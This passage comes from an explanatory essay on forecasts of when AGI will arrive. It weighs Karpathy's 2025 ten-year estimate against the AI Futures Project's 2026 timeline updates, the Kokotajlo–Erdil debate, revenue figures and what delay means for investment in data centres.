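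Sutton had called language models a dead end on the same podcast a few weeks earlier. Coogan blamed the whiplash on the two appearances together, and Marcus listed them one after the other. But Karpathy had published a reply to Sutton defending language models as a practical way to start. Listeners who remembered only that two famous researchers had criticised the technology would have mistaken Karpathy for a second opponent of it.

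Karpathy's most quoted word was "slop". He used it while explaining how little agents had helped him write nanochat, and complained that the industry was pretending such code was amazing. At almost the same moment, he called the models amazing and said they needed a lot of work. Roytburg placed the "slop" remark after Karpathy's estimate for AGI and a quotation that "the models are not there", which makes it read as a judgment of the technology as a whole. Wiblin later summarised Karpathy as having called agents slop and then "completely reversed his view" within two months, but the reversal concerned coding agents rather than the ten-year estimate.

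Karpathy also questioned the motives of people with shorter timelines. He told Patel that much of what he read on Twitter made no sense to him, and attributed some of it to fundraising and a wish for attention. This sounded like an admission because he was a founding member of OpenAI and had no agents to sell. Weber and Renbarger went further, writing that Altman and others had promoted the idea of imminent revolutionary AI because they needed to raise money. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a forecast, but the forecast may still be right. Karpathy said his own aim was for expectations to be "properly calibrated", partly because governments might make geopolitical mistakes based on wrong ones.

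The difference between two years and ten also mattered greatly to investors because they had money at stake. Oracle was building roughly $300 billion of infrastructure over five years, and TBPN Digest argues that such spending makes sense only if AI improves dramatically within three to five years, before the data centres lose their value. Most of the chips that Oracle installed in 2026 would be obsolete well before 2035. Even if an asset lasts, delay reduces what it is worth today. An investor who wants a return of 15% a year should pay about $76 today for $100 in two years, but only $25 for $100 in ten.

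This reasoning assumes that the money arrives only with AGI. Weber and Renbarger made a similar assumption when they wrote that the industry's economics were "built on a promise of imminent transformational change". Karpathy did not, because he thought existing demand would fill the data centres. Revenue in 2026 supported his view. According to Todd, superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined sales of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. High sales did not necessarily mean profits, since the companies were spending enormous sums, but customers paid for AI long before it could replace an employee outright.

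Weber and Renbarger's own example shows how large a gradual change can be. Amazon bought the warehouse robotics company Kiva in 2012 and had been automating its warehouses step by step since then. By October 2025 it aimed to automate 75% of its operations and believed robots would replace more than half a million jobs.

### The same date in December 2026

By December 2026 Karpathy's date was a little under nine years away, and other forecasts had moved much closer. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tracked a milestone it called the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of the year. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo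 and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

In November the group made a much larger change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers if it could have only one. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

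Nine years is again five to ten times as long as an expectation of about one year. But in 2025 Karpathy had been comparing his estimate with party talk and posts on Twitter, and now the comparison was with a published forecast from a research group that showed its calculations. The partygoers of 2025 had not been proved right, however. Those who expected AGI within a year had already been wrong, and with less than a month of 2026 left, Musk very probably had been too.

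The main reason for the November change was METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as in the past. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. A forecast that changes so much because of one report, much of it redacted, could change back. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

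Their simpler methods extend trends in AI research, such as how much Anthropic has automated and how much faster its staff say they work. Most of these give a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. None of them measures whether an agent can look after a firm's accounts or edit its videos. The forecast for white-collar work therefore rests on the assumption that automated researchers would quickly solve the remaining problems everywhere else.

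Patel made the same assumption in November 2026 when he predicted superintelligence by 2030. He expected automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. He still accepted most of what Karpathy had said about the models' weaknesses, but his timeline had become much shorter than Karpathy's, so those weaknesses alone cannot justify ten years. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in October Hassabis, who had rebuked the overclaiming about mathematics a year earlier, put AGI two to three years away.

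Some well-informed people expected a longer wait than Karpathy did. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, whose median estimate for full automation was 2040. Karpathy's 2035 is halfway between Erdil's date and Patel's 2030, though the three dates refer to different things. Full automation probably includes physical work, so it would come later than agents that can do an office job.

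Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. A median of 2040 is therefore compatible with a serious possibility of enormous change within two years. The same could be true of Karpathy's estimate. For illustration, if the chance of success is the same every year and the cumulative chance reaches 50% after ten years, the chance of success within the first three years is 19%. Investors who took "ten years" to mean "not before ten years" had ruled out earlier success, which the estimate allows.

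The accuracy of the 2025 forecasts varied with their subject. Todd compared a range of them with events over the following 18 months and found that most people had expected AI to improve too slowly. Company leaders were the main exception, but they were only a little too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months typically took six to 18. If the one to two years expected at house parties also stretched to as much as three times as long, the wait would be at most six years, well short of Karpathy's ten.

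Most of these forecasts concerned benchmarks and revenue, which are easier to predict and measure than the arrival of AGI. The cautious forecasters were right about jobs and GDP, since most had expected no large effect by late 2026 and there was none. Karpathy's estimate depends partly on whether employers would choose agents over people, where cautious forecasts had been accurate, but also on what agents can do, which those forecasts had underestimated.

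Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on more than Patel had expected when he arranged their debate. Neither thought 20% and 50% were very far apart. Both thought that a sensible plan was needed with either number, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a treaty on superintelligence. Erdil, who had the long timeline, expected that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
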